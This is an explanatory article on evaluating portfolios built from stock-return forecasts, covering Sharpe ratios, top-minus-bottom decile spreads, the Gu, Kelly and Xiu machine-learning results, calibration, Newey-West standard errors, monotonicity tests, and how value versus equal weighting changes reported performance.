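# Evaluating portfolios built on return forecasts: spreads, alpha and the comparison of many models

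## What is a return-forecast portfolio?

A return-forecast portfolio is a set of stock positions chosen by a fixed rule from predictions of the stocks' returns. A researcher fits a model that predicts next month's return for every stock, ranks the stocks by that prediction, buys the ones near the top and bets against the ones near the bottom. Repeating this every month over decades of past data gives a series of profits and losses. If the forecasts contain real information, the average profit should be positive and large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, ran this test on a dozen forecasting models with sixty years of US data, and researchers still compare new models with theirs.

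### Excess returns, short sales and self-financing portfolios

An excess return is a return minus the return over the same period on a safe short-term asset, usually a US Treasury bill. If a stock gains 1.5% in a month when bills pay 0.3%, its excess return is 1.2%. Researchers subtract the 0.3% because an investor could have earned it without risk.

The cross-section of stocks is the whole set of stocks at one date. A cross-sectional forecast predicts which of them will do better than the others next month, whereas a time-series forecast predicts whether one asset, such as the market index, will go up or down. A model that is useful for one can be useless for the other. Return-forecast portfolios mostly test cross-sectional forecasts.

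Betting against a stock requires short selling. The investor borrows a share, sells it for $50, and later buys a share to return to the lender. The investor makes $5 if the price has dropped to $45 by then, and loses $10 if it has risen to $60.

Now suppose an investor sells $100 of some stocks short and spends the proceeds on $100 of other stocks. The portfolio is self-financing: the short sales pay for the purchases. If the purchased stocks gain 2% and the shorted stocks gain 0.5%, the profit is $1.50, or 1.5% of the money on one side. Notice that both groups went up and the portfolio made money anyway, because only the difference between them counts. The safe return drops out too, since (2% − 0.3%) − (0.5% − 0.3%) is still 1.5%. (Real brokers want collateral and charge for borrowed shares, which the basic calculation ignores.)

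### Sharpe ratios and t-statistics

The Sharpe ratio measures profit relative to its variability by dividing the average excess return by the standard deviation of excess returns. For a self-financing portfolio, the numerator is the average return, with nothing subtracted. A portfolio that earns 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2. If the months are independent, the average grows by a factor of 12 over a year and the standard deviation by the square root of 12. The annualised ratio is therefore 0.2 × √12, or about 0.69. Holding the S&P 500 index of large US companies gave an annualised Sharpe ratio of 0.51 between 1987 and 2016, according to Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), the working-paper version of the same study.

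A portfolio's average return also depends on luck. The standard error of the average is roughly how far it would stray from the true value if history ran again with different luck. If monthly returns are independent, it equals their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of months. With a standard deviation of 5% and 360 months of data, the standard error is 0.26%. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, so an average of 1% has a t-statistic of about 3.8. With only 60 months, the standard error would be 0.65% and the t-statistic about 1.5.

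Researchers interpret these numbers against a null hypothesis, usually that the true average is zero. The p-value is the probability of a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is about 0.00014 for a t-statistic of 3.8 and about 0.13 for a t-statistic of 1.5. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, which means a t-statistic above about 1.96 or below about -1.96. This threshold assumes a single test, so it is not valid when someone has tried many models and reports the best.

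One strategy in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) adjusted its holding of the S&P 500 according to a small neural network's forecasts. From 1987 to 2021 it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.492 with a standard error of 0.196, giving a t-statistic of 2.50 and a p-value of about 0.01. That standard error ignores the estimation error in the network's forecasts. When Barendse and Cheng included this error, the Sharpe ratio fell only to 0.487, but the standard error rose to 0.273 and the t-statistic fell to 1.78, which is not significant at the 5% level.

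### Why accuracy alone is not enough

The obvious alternative to building a portfolio is to compare each forecast with the return that followed. Researchers do this as well, usually with an out-of-sample R-squared, where "out-of-sample" means measured on data that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. Gu and colleagues define it as

$$R^2_{\text{oos}} = 1 - \frac{\sum (r - \hat{r})^2}{\sum r^2}$$

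Here $r$ is a stock's excess return in a month, $\hat{r}$ is its forecast, and the sums run over all stocks and months in the test period. Perfect forecasts score 100%, forecasting zero for every stock scores 0%, and worse forecasts score below zero.

Forecasts of the whole market are more often compared with the historical average return than with a forecast of zero, as in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026). For individual stocks, the historical average is so noisy that it usually does worse than zero, so beating it proves little. Gu and colleagues found that switching the benchmark from zero to the historical average raised every model's monthly R-squared by roughly three percentage points. Their best model scored 0.40% against zero, so the choice of benchmark affects R-squared far more than the choice of model.

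An R-squared of 0.40% is tiny. If a stock's monthly excess return is typically 15 percentage points away from zero, a forecast with that R-squared reduces the typical error from 15 points to about 14.97. Such a low value is to be expected because, as Kelly and Xiu (2023) explain in *Financial Machine Learning*, investors compete to exploit whatever is predictable, which leaves prices to move mostly on news that nobody foresaw. An R-squared of 20% for a monthly stock forecast would more likely be the result of a coding error than a real discovery.

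Such a small number can still be worth money, because a portfolio averages over many stocks. A tenth of a market with 6,200 stocks is 620 stocks. If each has 15 points of independent noise, the noise in their average is 15/√620, or about 0.6 points, while averaging doesn't shrink any real difference in expected return between the top and bottom groups. In practice the noise shrinks less because stocks move together, although buying one group and shorting the other cancels some of the common movement.

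For an investor who moves in and out of a single asset, there is even a formula for the gain. Gu and colleagues take it from work by the economists John Campbell and Samuel Thompson:

$$SR^* = \sqrt{\frac{SR^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}}$$

$SR$ is the Sharpe ratio from holding the asset throughout, and $SR^*$ is the ratio from acting on the forecasts. With monthly data, an R-squared of 1% raises an annualised Sharpe ratio from 0.50 to about 0.61.

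R-squared can also miss what matters to a long-short investor. It measures errors in the level of returns, but *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) points out that such an investor needs to know which stocks will do relatively well. Suppose three stocks return 3%, 1% and −1%, and a model predicts 13%, 11% and 9%. The model ranks the stocks perfectly, yet its R-squared is about −2,600%. Conversely, a model that gives every stock the same forecast may have a positive R-squared because it anticipates moves in the whole market, but it offers no way to choose between stocks.

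Gu and colleagues fitted their models to minimise forecast errors, without considering trading profits, so portfolio profits also provide a partly separate check on the models. However, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), sorting stocks into extreme groups magnifies small statistical differences and can weight the portfolio towards stocks that are hard to trade. Most studies therefore report both R-squared and portfolio performance.

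### Training, validation and test periods

A flexible model can fit past returns closely by fitting their noise, which will not repeat. Performance on the data used to fit the model therefore overstates performance on new data. *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion* (2016) shows that choosing a strategy's settings to maximise its Sharpe ratio on one data set inflates the ratio on that data set.

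The standard defence is to split history into consecutive training, validation and test periods. The researcher estimates the model's coefficients on the training period. Most machine-learning models also have settings that the researcher must fix beforehand, such as how heavily to penalise large coefficients or how deep to let a decision tree grow. To choose them, the researcher fits the model on the training period under several settings and keeps the one whose forecasts have the smallest errors on the validation period. Because the validation period has now influenced the model, its results are not a fair test either, so the researcher reserves the test period for measuring how well the finished model forecasts.

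Gu and colleagues started with 1957–1974 for training, 1975–1986 for validation and 1987–2016 for testing. Each year they refitted the models, extending the training period by a year and moving the twelve-year validation window forward by a year. Every forecast used only earlier returns. Forecasts for 1987 came from models trained on data up to 1974, and forecasts for 2016 came from models trained on data up to 2003 and tuned on 2004–2015.

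This protects against a model that has fitted its own test data, but less against researchers who already know how the test period turned out. Forecasts of the overall market have only several hundred monthly returns to draw on, and Kelly and Xiu acknowledge that after a few research attempts, the results can no longer plausibly be called out-of-sample.

### From sorting on one characteristic to sorting on a forecast

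Portfolio sorts are much older than machine learning in finance. Kelly and Xiu trace them to Sanjoy Basu, who in 1977 divided stocks into five groups by price-to-earnings ratio and compared the groups' later returns. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French made the method standard in 1992. The classic characteristics are size (the market value of a company's shares), book-to-market (the accounting value of its equity relative to the market value) and past return, usually over about a year. Small companies, companies with high book-to-market ratios and recent winners (a pattern called momentum) have tended to earn higher returns than their opposites.

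Sorting stocks on one characteristic is a crude forecast that returns rise or fall with that characteristic. It requires no estimation, which is why Kelly and Xiu describe it as a prediction model with zero parameters. But sorting on several characteristics at once soon leaves too few stocks in each group. Ten groups for each of three characteristics make 1,000 combinations, with an average of about six stocks each in a market of 6,200, and by 2020 the literature had proposed hundreds of characteristics.

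A model can combine all of a stock's characteristics into a single predicted return, which is then used to sort stocks into portfolios. Robert Haugen and Nardin Baker did this in 1996 with a linear regression on roughly 40 variables, and Jonathan Lewellen did it in 2015 with 15. Both studies re-estimated their regressions over time and judged them by the out-of-sample performance of the resulting portfolios. The portfolios are formed the same way when a neural network replaces the linear regression.

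### The Gu, Kelly and Xiu study

Gu and colleagues applied this procedure on a much larger scale. Their data cover nearly 30,000 stocks from the three main US exchanges between March 1957 and December 2016, with more than 6,200 stocks in an average month. They collected 94 characteristics for each stock, let the effect of each characteristic vary with eight economic indicators, such as the Treasury-bill rate, and added 74 industry labels, for a total of 94 × (8 + 1) + 74 = 920 predictors. Because companies publish their accounts with a delay, they lagged quarterly figures by at least four months and annual figures by at least six, to keep the forecasts from using information that investors did not yet have.

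They compared thirteen models. Ordinary linear regression on all 920 predictors scored an R-squared of −3.46% a month, far worse than forecasting zero, and they left it out of the portfolio tests. The other twelve were:

- a linear regression on size, book-to-market and momentum only, as a simple benchmark;
- the elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero;
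- principal components regression and partial least squares, which compress the predictors into a few weighted combinations;
- a generalised linear model, which allows a curved relationship for each predictor but no interactions between predictors;
- random forests and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees;
- five neural networks with one to five hidden layers, all of them small (the deepest has layers of 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 units).

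At the end of each month in the 30-year test period, all stocks were sorted into ten groups by each model's forecasts. Each model's portfolio bought the group with the highest forecasts and sold short the group with the lowest.

Later work has both built on the study and tested its results. *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo* (2026) still uses its neural networks as a benchmark for a new model, although it acknowledges that the two studies differ too much in stocks, predictors and portfolio construction for a controlled comparison. Barendse and Cheng repeated the study with nine of its models and data to 2021, making some changes to the networks and the portfolio rule. Monthly R-squared ranged from 0.07% to 0.33%. Seven of the nine long-short portfolios had Sharpe ratios clearly above zero. The exceptions were those based on the four- and five-layer networks, although the four-layer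 network had produced the best portfolio in the original study.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2022) questioned the choice of predictors, because researchers had discovered many of the 94 characteristics by looking at the same decades of returns, and an investor in 1987 could not have known which ones to collect. They instead gave their own models a broad universe of signals built from company accounts, without picking the ones that later became famous. The strategies still earned positive and statistically significant returns, but significantly weaker ones than earlier studies had reported, especially in portfolios that weight stocks by market value.

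## What does the top-minus-bottom spread measure?

The top-minus-bottom spread measures how much more the stocks with the highest forecasts earned than the stocks with the lowest. It depends on how well a model ranks stocks, especially at the two ends of the ranking, and on how much stock returns differ from one another. It does not depend on whether the forecasts are the right size, so tripling every forecast would leave the spread unchanged.

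### Building the spread

The construction has seven steps:

1. At the end of a month, forecast next month's excess return for every stock.
2. Rank the stocks by forecast.
3. Cut the ranking into ten groups (deciles) with equal numbers of stocks.
4. Choose the weights within each group. In a value-weighted portfolio, a stock's weight is its market value divided by the total market value of its group.
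5. Hold the stocks for a month and work out each group's return.
6. Subtract the bottom group's return from the top group's return.
7. Repeat with new forecasts at the end of the next month.

In symbols, the spread in month $t+1$ is

$$S_{t+1} = \sum_{i \in H_t} w_{i,t}\, r_{i,t+1} \;-\; \sum_{i \in L_t} w_{i,t}\, r_{i,t+1}$$

where $H_t$ and $L_t$ are the groups with the highest and lowest forecasts at the end of month $t$, $r_{i,t+1}$ is the return on stock $i$ over the following month, and the weights $w_{i,t}$ add up to one within each group. Suppose the top group has just two stocks, a $9 billion company that gains 1% and a $1 billion company that gains 6%. Its value-weighted return is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. If the bottom group earns 0.2%, the spread is 1.3%. Thirty years of this give 360 monthly spreads, and the headline result is their average.

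The forecasts affect the result only by determining which group each stock is in. Two companies in the top group with equal market value get equal weights, even if the model predicts a 2% return for one and 10% for the other.

Studies define the spread differently, so it helps to check the definition before comparing numbers. *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (Yılkı, 2026) uses fifths rather than tenths, which is sensible with only 255 companies. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) uses tenths but puts half of each dollar into the long leg and half into the short leg (½H − ½L), so a plain spread of 2% appears in its tables as 1%. The Sharpe ratio is the same either way, because the average and the standard deviation are both halved.

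### From correlation to spread

Under some simplifying assumptions, there is a formula for how large the spread should be. Take all the stocks in one month. Let $\rho$ be the correlation across stocks between forecast and return, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of returns across stocks. Rescale the forecasts so that they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and call the result $x$. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal, a stock's expected return is a straight-line function of its forecast:

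$$E[r \mid x] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,x$$

where $\mu$ is the average return across all stocks. The next step is to find the average $x$ in the top group. In a normal distribution, the top tenth starts 1.2816 standard deviations above the mean, and the average within it is

$$E[x \mid x > 1.2816] = \frac{\phi(1.2816)}{0.10} \approx 1.755$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve. The average in the bottom group is −1.755 by symmetry. Subtracting one group's expected return from the other's removes $\mu$ and leaves

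$$E[S] = 2 \times 1.755 \times \rho\,\sigma \approx 3.51\,\rho\,\sigma$$

With a correlation of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 12%, the expected spread is 3.51 × 0.03 × 12%, or about 1.26% a month. That is a large spread for such a weak forecast. If you picked two stocks at random, the one with the higher forecast would do better only about 51% of the time.

Investment managers call $\rho$ the information coefficient. *Signal Correlation, IC, and PnL Dependence* (2026) credits the basic relationship to Richard Grinold, who in 1989 wrote the expected return from stock picking as the product of volatility, the information coefficient and a stock's score. In *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models*, Zhang, Guo and Cao (2020) derive a constant of 2.80 for fifths, instead of 3.51. Narrower groups have a wider expected spread but are noisier because they contain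 fewer stocks.

The formula also shows why a tiny R-squared can accompany a large spread. When the forecasts are the right size, the R-squared for differences between stocks is $\rho^2$. An R-squared of 0.4% means a correlation of about 0.063, and an expected spread of 3.51 × 0.063 × 12%, or roughly 2.7% a month. Because the spread is proportional to the square root of the R-squared, cutting the R-squared to a quarter only halves the spread. Cochrane, in *Asset Pricing*, uses the same calculation to explain momentum profits. An R-squared of 0.25% implies a spread of about 2% a month, more than the 1.31% that past winners earned over past losers between 1963 and 1993. He describes sorting as one of several "clever magnifying glasses" that make small facts economically interesting.

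Several of the assumptions are doubtful:

- Forecasts from flexible models need not be normal. If more of them are extreme, the top and bottom groups will be further apart than 3.51 standard deviations.
- The derivation weights stocks equally. A value-weighted spread will be smaller if the model is worse at forecasting large companies.
- The derivation gives every stock the same volatility. *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021) relaxes this for models that forecast each stock's return relative to its own volatility, in which case the average volatility across stocks replaces $\sigma$.
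- The correlation and the standard deviation both change from month to month. If the model tends to do well in months when stock returns are far apart, the average spread will be larger than the average correlation suggests.
- An R-squared calculated over all stocks and months also gives credit for anticipating moves in the whole market, which cancel out of the spread.

Even if every assumption held, the formula would give only an average. Zhang and colleagues simulated a forecast with a true correlation of 0.03. The top fifth of stocks did worse than the bottom fifth in 28% of the simulations with 500 stocks and in 3% of those with 5,000.

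Real spreads vary much more than they would if stocks moved independently. If 6,200 stocks had independent noise of 12%, the spread between the top and bottom tenths would have a monthly standard deviation of about 0.7%, compared with 5.8% for Gu and colleagues' best portfolio. Value weighting explains part of the gap because it puts most of the money into relatively few companies. Much of the rest presumably comes from stocks in the same leg rising and falling together.

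A model can have a higher correlation than another but a smaller spread, because the correlation uses every stock and the spread uses only those with the highest and lowest forecasts. This can happen when the model ranks the middle of the market well but fails to separate the best stocks from ordinary ones.

### The value-weighted results of Gu, Kelly and Xiu

Gu and colleagues report the following value-weighted results for 1987–2016. The Sharpe ratios are annualised, and all other figures are monthly percentages. The predicted spread is the top group's average forecast minus the bottom group's.

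| Model | Predicted spread | Realised spread | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 1.67 | 0.94 | 5.33 | 0.61 |
| Partial least squares | 3.09 | 1.02 | 4.88 | 0.72 |
| Principal components regression | 2.70 | 1.22 | 4.82 | 0.88 |
| Elastic net | 1.70 | 0.60 | 5.37 | 0.39 |
| Generalised linear model | 2.27 | 1.06 | 4.79 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 1.62 | 5.75 | 0.98 |
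| Boosted trees | 1.56 | 0.99 | 4.22 | 0.81 |
| Neural network, 1 layer | 2.57 | 1.81 | 5.34 | 1.17 |
| Neural network, 2 layers | 2.22 | 1.92 | 5.75 | 1.16 |
| Neural network, 3 layers | 1.86 | 2.12 | 6.13 | 1.20 |
| Neural network, 4 layers (NN4) | 2.01 | 2.26 | 5.80 | 1.35 |
| Neural network, 5 layers | 2.22 | 1.97 | 5.93 | 1.15 |

NN4 earned 2.26% a month, against 0.94% for the regression on size, book-to-market and momentum. Its returns were only slightly more variable, so its Sharpe ratio was more than twice as high. Both models did better with equal weights. The average returns of the three-layer and five-layer networks are swapped in a later table of the same study. The figures here are the ones that match the returns of the separate groups.

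These spreads are roughly the size the formula predicts. If returns had a standard deviation of 12%, the formula would give spreads of 2.4% to 2.7% for the trees and neural networks, which had R-squared values between 0.33% and 0.40%. The networks' actual spreads were between 1.8% and 2.3%. For the three-variable regression, which had an R-squared of 0.16%, the formula would give about 1.7%, and the actual spread was a little over half of that.

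A higher R-squared did not always mean a larger spread, however. Boosted trees had a higher R-squared than principal components regression (0.26%) but a smaller spread and a lower Sharpe ratio. Gu and colleagues also tried using whichever model had the best R-squared on the validation data each year. This gave the highest R-squared of all, 0.45%, but a Sharpe ratio of 1.23, below that of NN4.

### Ranking and calibration

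Partial least squares predicted a spread of 3.09% a month and earned 1.02%. Its ranking was useful, since the top group beat the bottom group, but the predicted spread was about three times the actual one. The random forest's forecasts were too close together, with a predicted spread of 0.83% and an actual spread of 1.62%.

A model is calibrated if stocks that it expects to earn one percentage point more do earn one point more on average. Calibration and ranking are separate skills, which the individual groups show more clearly:

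| Group | NN4 predicted | NN4 realised | Partial least squares predicted | Partial least squares realised | Random forest predicted | Random forest realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −0.12 | −0.52 | −0.83 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.21 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
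| 6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 1.23 |
| 10 (highest) | 1.89 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.53 |

NN4 was well calibrated. In groups 2 to 9, its average forecast was within 0.08 percentage points of the average return, and only the bottom group was far off. Partial least squares forecast a loss of 0.83% a month for its bottom group, but those stocks gained 0.29%.

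The spread is blind to such errors, but R-squared is not. If the forecasts are $k$ times as far apart as they should be and get the average return right, the R-squared for differences between stocks is

$$R^2 = \rho^2\,(2k - k^2)$$

With a correlation of 0.05, the R-squared is 0.25% for forecasts of the right size, zero for forecasts twice as far apart, and −0.75% for forecasts three times as far apart. (Partial least squares still managed a positive R-squared of 0.27%. One likely reason is that R-squared counts all stocks equally, and the model's equal-weighted spread was twice its value-weighted one.)

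Rahimikia and colleagues found extreme cases of this in daily US data from 2001 to 2023. They used Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model from Amazon, without any training on stock returns. Given 512 days of past returns for each stock, it had an R-squared of −1.37%, worse than forecasting zero for every stock. Yet its equal-weighted long-short portfolio earned 20% a year before trading costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.92. After further training on financial data, Chronos had a similar R-squared of −1.89%, but its portfolio's return was close to zero. An investor could not have told from R-squared alone which version ranked stocks usefully.

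Calibration still matters to an investor who wants to know whether a trade will earn more than it costs, or how much to bet on each stock.

### How precise is the average?

The Sharpe ratio of a spread is enough to work out its t-statistic approximately. If $\bar{S}$ is the average monthly spread, $s$ its standard deviation and $T$ the number of months, then

$$t = \frac{\bar{S}}{s/\sqrt{T}} = \left(\frac{\bar{S}}{s}\sqrt{12}\right) \times \sqrt{\frac{T}{12}}$$

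The expression in brackets is the annualised Sharpe ratio, and $T/12$ is the number of years, so the t-statistic is the annualised Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. Over 30 years, the t-statistic is 1.35 × √30, or about 7.4, for NN4, 3.3 for the three-variable regression and 2.1 for the elastic net. By the same formula, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.61 takes about ten years to reach a t-statistic of 1.96, and one with a ratio of 1.35 takes about two.

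The calculation assumes that one month's spread doesn't help predict the next month's. If good months tend to follow good months, 360 months contain less independent information than the calculation assumes, and the usual standard error is too small. This can easily happen when the signal changes slowly, so that the portfolio holds mostly the same stocks for many months, or when a researcher holds each portfolio for a year and starts a new one every month.

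The standard remedy comes from Whitney Newey and Kenneth West, who published it in 1987. Let $\hat\gamma_0$ be the variance of the monthly spread and $\hat\gamma_j$ the covariance between spreads $j$ months apart. The Newey-West standard error is the square root of

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(1 - \frac{j}{L+1}\right)\hat\gamma_j\right]$$

When the covariances are zero, this is the ordinary formula. Positive covariances make the standard error larger, and negative ones make it smaller. The researcher chooses $L$, the number of lags. The weights shrink as the gap between months grows because long-lag covariances are hard to estimate. The shrinking weights also keep the estimated variance from becoming negative.

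Suppose NN4's spread had a correlation of 0.1 between consecutive months and none at longer gaps. With six lags, the estimated variance of the average would be 1 + 2 × (6/7) × 0.1, or 1.17, times the estimate that assumes uncorrelated months. The standard error would rise by 8%, and the t-statistic would fall from 7.4 to 6.8.

Yılkı tested whether the text of companies' annual reports predicts their stock returns. A company's score stays the same for twelve months, until its next report, so monthly regression estimates up to eleven months apart are correlated. Adjusting for this correlation with six lags reduced the main t-statistic from 2.80 to 2.60 in absolute value. Six lags cover only about half of the eleven months, so the adjusted figure may still be too high.

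### The middle groups and the two legs

The spread uses the returns of only two groups out of ten, so 80% of the stocks have no effect on it. Much of NN4's profit comes from the ends of the ranking. Its returns rise by 0.85 points between groups 1 and 2 and by 0.49 points between groups 9 and 10. These two steps make up 59% of the spread, whereas a normal distribution would imply about 40%. The same two steps make up 54% of the predicted spread, so the model also predicted that the extreme stocks would be unusual.

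The spread also doesn't show how much each leg contributed to the profit, which depends on the benchmark. NN4's top group gained 1.75% a month and its bottom group lost 0.52%, so the long leg earned about three-quarters of the profit when measured from zero. But an investor could have earned something by buying ordinary stocks, and groups 5 and 6 gained an average of 0.77% a month. The top group beat that average by 0.98 percentage points and the bottom group fell short of it by 1.29, so the short leg contributed more by this measure. Regressing each leg on factors is a more careful way to compare them.

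The three-variable regression's bottom group gained 0.40% a month. Shorting those stocks therefore lost money on average, but it offset some of the long leg's market exposure.

The contributions also changed over time. Gu and colleagues plotted the cumulative return of each leg and found that the short side of every portfolio was essentially flat after 2000. The stocks with the lowest forecasts no longer fell, on average, so shorting them would have earned almost nothing by itself. A 30-year average does not show this change, which matters for estimating what the strategy might earn in the future.

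### Do returns rise steadily across the groups?

If a model really measures expected returns, each group should earn more than the one below it. A large spread does not guarantee this, because nine groups could earn the same while one group at the top or bottom accounts for the entire spread.

Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, developed a test that uses all the groups. With ten groups there are nine steps from one group to the next. Let $\Delta_i$ be the expected return of group $i$ minus that of group $i-1$. The null hypothesis is that none of the steps is positive, and the alternative is that all of them are. The test statistic is the smallest estimated step:

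$$J = \min_{i=2,\dots,10} \hat\Delta_i$$

The logic is that if even the smallest step is positive, they all are. To allow for noise, Patton and Timmermann use a bootstrap, which builds artificial histories by drawing months at random from the real one. They draw blocks of consecutive months, ten months long on average, to preserve any dependence over time, and they use the same months for all ten groups to preserve the way the groups move together. They then subtract the steps found in the real data, so that the artificial histories come from a world where all groups have the same expected return. The p-value is the share of these histories in which the smallest step is larger than the real one. (They also divide each step by its standard error, because some steps are much noisier than others.)

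The test can reject the null hypothesis even when the smallest estimated step is negative. If all the groups had the same expected return, chance would usually make at least one of the nine steps clearly negative, so a smallest step only slightly below zero can be evidence of a steady rise. When Patton and Timmermann sorted stocks by earnings relative to price, average returns fell by tiny amounts at three of the nine steps, and the p-value was still 0.008.

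Momentum gave a different result. From 1963 to 2006, the top tenth of stocks by past return beat the bottom tenth by 1.47% a month, with a t-statistic of 5.67. But the monotonicity test did not confirm that returns rose steadily across the groups. Its p-value was 0.29, mainly because returns fell by 0.10 points between the fourth and fifth groups. In data going back to the 1920s, the dip disappeared and the p-value was 0.002, so the dip in the shorter sample may have been noise.

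The monotonicity test requires evidence about every step, so it is less sensitive than a t-test on the spread. Patton and Timmermann simulated 966 months of returns in which each group truly earned 0.05 points more than the one below. The monotonicity test detected the pattern in 47% of simulations, while the t-test found a positive spread in 59%. They also simulated returns that rose overall but fell at every second step. When these steps were larger, the t-test found a positive spread in 77% of simulations, and the monotonicity test almost never indicated a steady rise.

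An older test by the economist Frank Wolak reverses the hypotheses. It assumes that returns never fall from one group to the next and is used to look for evidence against that assumption. When Patton and Timmermann applied it to eight common ways of sorting stocks, it did not reject the assumption for any of them, including dividend yield, where even the spread was insignificant. When data are noisy, the test can miss real declines, so a failure to reject is only weak evidence that the assumption holds.

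The newer test also has a serious weakness, which Romano and Wolf (2013) pointed out. Its two hypotheses leave out many patterns, such as returns that rise and then fall or level off. In these cases the test can have a high probability of wrongly indicating that returns rise at every step. Romano and Wolf proposed alternative tests without this problem.

One of Patton and Timmermann's own results may be an example. They sorted stocks by beta, which measures how strongly a stock reacts to market movements, and found a spread of only 0.10% a month, with a t-statistic of 0.34. Their test nevertheless indicated that average returns rise steadily with beta, with a p-value of 0.04. Yet average returns fell at five of the nine steps from one group to the next, and the top group earned less than the fourth. The group averages are therefore worth checking as well as the p-value.

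In the results of Gu and colleagues, NN4's average return rises at all nine steps from the bottom group to the top. The random forest has a respectable spread of 1.62% a month, but its groups 3 to 7 all earned between 0.57% and 0.67%. It was good at identifying unusually strong and weak stocks but barely distinguished among the half of the market in between. The elastic net was weaker at the top, where the stocks it ranked highest earned 0.84%, slightly less than those in its sixth group.

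## How much do the researcher's choices change the result?

Researchers with the same forecasts and stock returns can report very different spreads, because there are many ways to build a top-minus-bottom portfolio. NN4, the best model in the study by Gu and colleagues, has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.35 with value weights and 2.45 with equal weights. Choices in training the model can matter just as much.

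### Choices in building the portfolio

Anyone who sorts stocks has to decide:

- whether to weight the stocks in each group by market value or equally;
- whether to leave out microcaps, usually meaning stocks smaller than the 20th percentile of market value on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE);
- whether to leave out other stocks, such as those priced below $1 or $5, banks, or companies that are losing money;
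- whether to set the boundaries between groups (the breakpoints) using all stocks or only NYSE stocks;
- how many groups to form, usually five or ten;
- how often to sort again, and how long to wait before using a company's accounts.

The choice of breakpoints matters because NYSE companies are much bigger than Nasdaq companies. Walter, Weber and Weiss report average market values of about $5 billion and $1 billion in *Non-Standard Errors in Portfolio Sorts* (2022). If a market has 2,000 NYSE stocks and 4,200 others, and stocks are sorted into tenths, breakpoints based on all stocks put 620 in the top group. NYSE breakpoints put 200 NYSE stocks there, plus every other stock with a forecast above the same cut-off. If a fifth of the others qualify, the top group has 1,040 stocks. So when small companies tend to have extreme forecasts, NYSE breakpoints make the outer groups larger and less extreme,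 which usually lowers the spread.

Most of these decisions have no single right answer. For example, excluding financial companies makes sense when sorting stocks by profitability, because they borrow so much that their accounts are hard to compare with other companies'. But it also removes about 15% of the market.

### Why equal weighting favours small stocks

About half of the stocks in the data used by Walter and colleagues are microcaps, but together they make up only a small fraction of the market's value. In a group with one company worth $10 billion and nine worth $50 million each, for example, value weighting puts 96% of the money into the large company, while equal weighting puts 90% into the nine small ones.

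Gu and colleagues report results for both methods and for equal weighting without microcaps. The table shows annualised Sharpe ratios for six of their models, with the average monthly spread in brackets.

| Model | Value-weighted | Equal-weighted | Equal-weighted, no microcaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 0.61 (0.94%) | 0.83 (1.34%) | 0.81 (1.32%) |
| Elastic net | 0.39 (0.60%) | 1.33 (2.11%) | 0.90 (1.27%) |
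| Principal components regression | 0.88 (1.22%) | 1.89 (2.45%) | 1.48 (1.97%) |
| Random forest | 0.98 (1.62%) | 1.48 (2.38%) | 1.22 (1.86%) |
| Boosted trees | 0.81 (0.99%) | 1.73 (2.14%) | 1.42 (1.58%) |
| NN4 | 1.35 (2.26%) | 2.45 (3.33%) | 1.69 (2.26%) |

Switching NN4's portfolio from value weights to equal weights without microcaps leaves the average spread at 2.26% but raises the Sharpe ratio from 1.35 to 1.69, because the standard deviation falls from 5.80% to 4.63%. The standard deviation presumably falls because the money is divided among more companies. Adding the microcaps back raises the Sharpe ratio again, because higher returns on these tiny stocks lift the average spread to 3.33% while the standard deviation barely changes (4.71%).

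Almost all of that extra return comes from the long leg. With microcaps included, the top group's average return rises from 1.39% to 2.37% a month, while the bottom group's falls only from −0.87% to −0.95%. To earn the higher return, an investor would have had to buy shares in many tiny companies every month, and trading costs could take much of the profit.

Tiny stocks may look so predictable for several reasons. Walter and colleagues suggest that small companies are more exposed to risks that investors demand extra return for bearing, and perhaps to mispricing. Some of the return may also be an illusion created by how prices are recorded. Suppose buyers of a stock offer $0.98 and sellers ask $1.02. If the last trade in March is at $0.98 and the last trade in April is at $1.02, the recorded return for April is 4.1%, even though neither quote has changed. The low price in March also makes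 the stock look like a recent loser. Gu and colleagues' models rely heavily on last month's return and tend to predict that losers will rebound, especially among small stocks, so they may partly be forecasting these moves between the two quotes. For a large company's shares, the gap between the quotes is usually a tiny fraction of the price.

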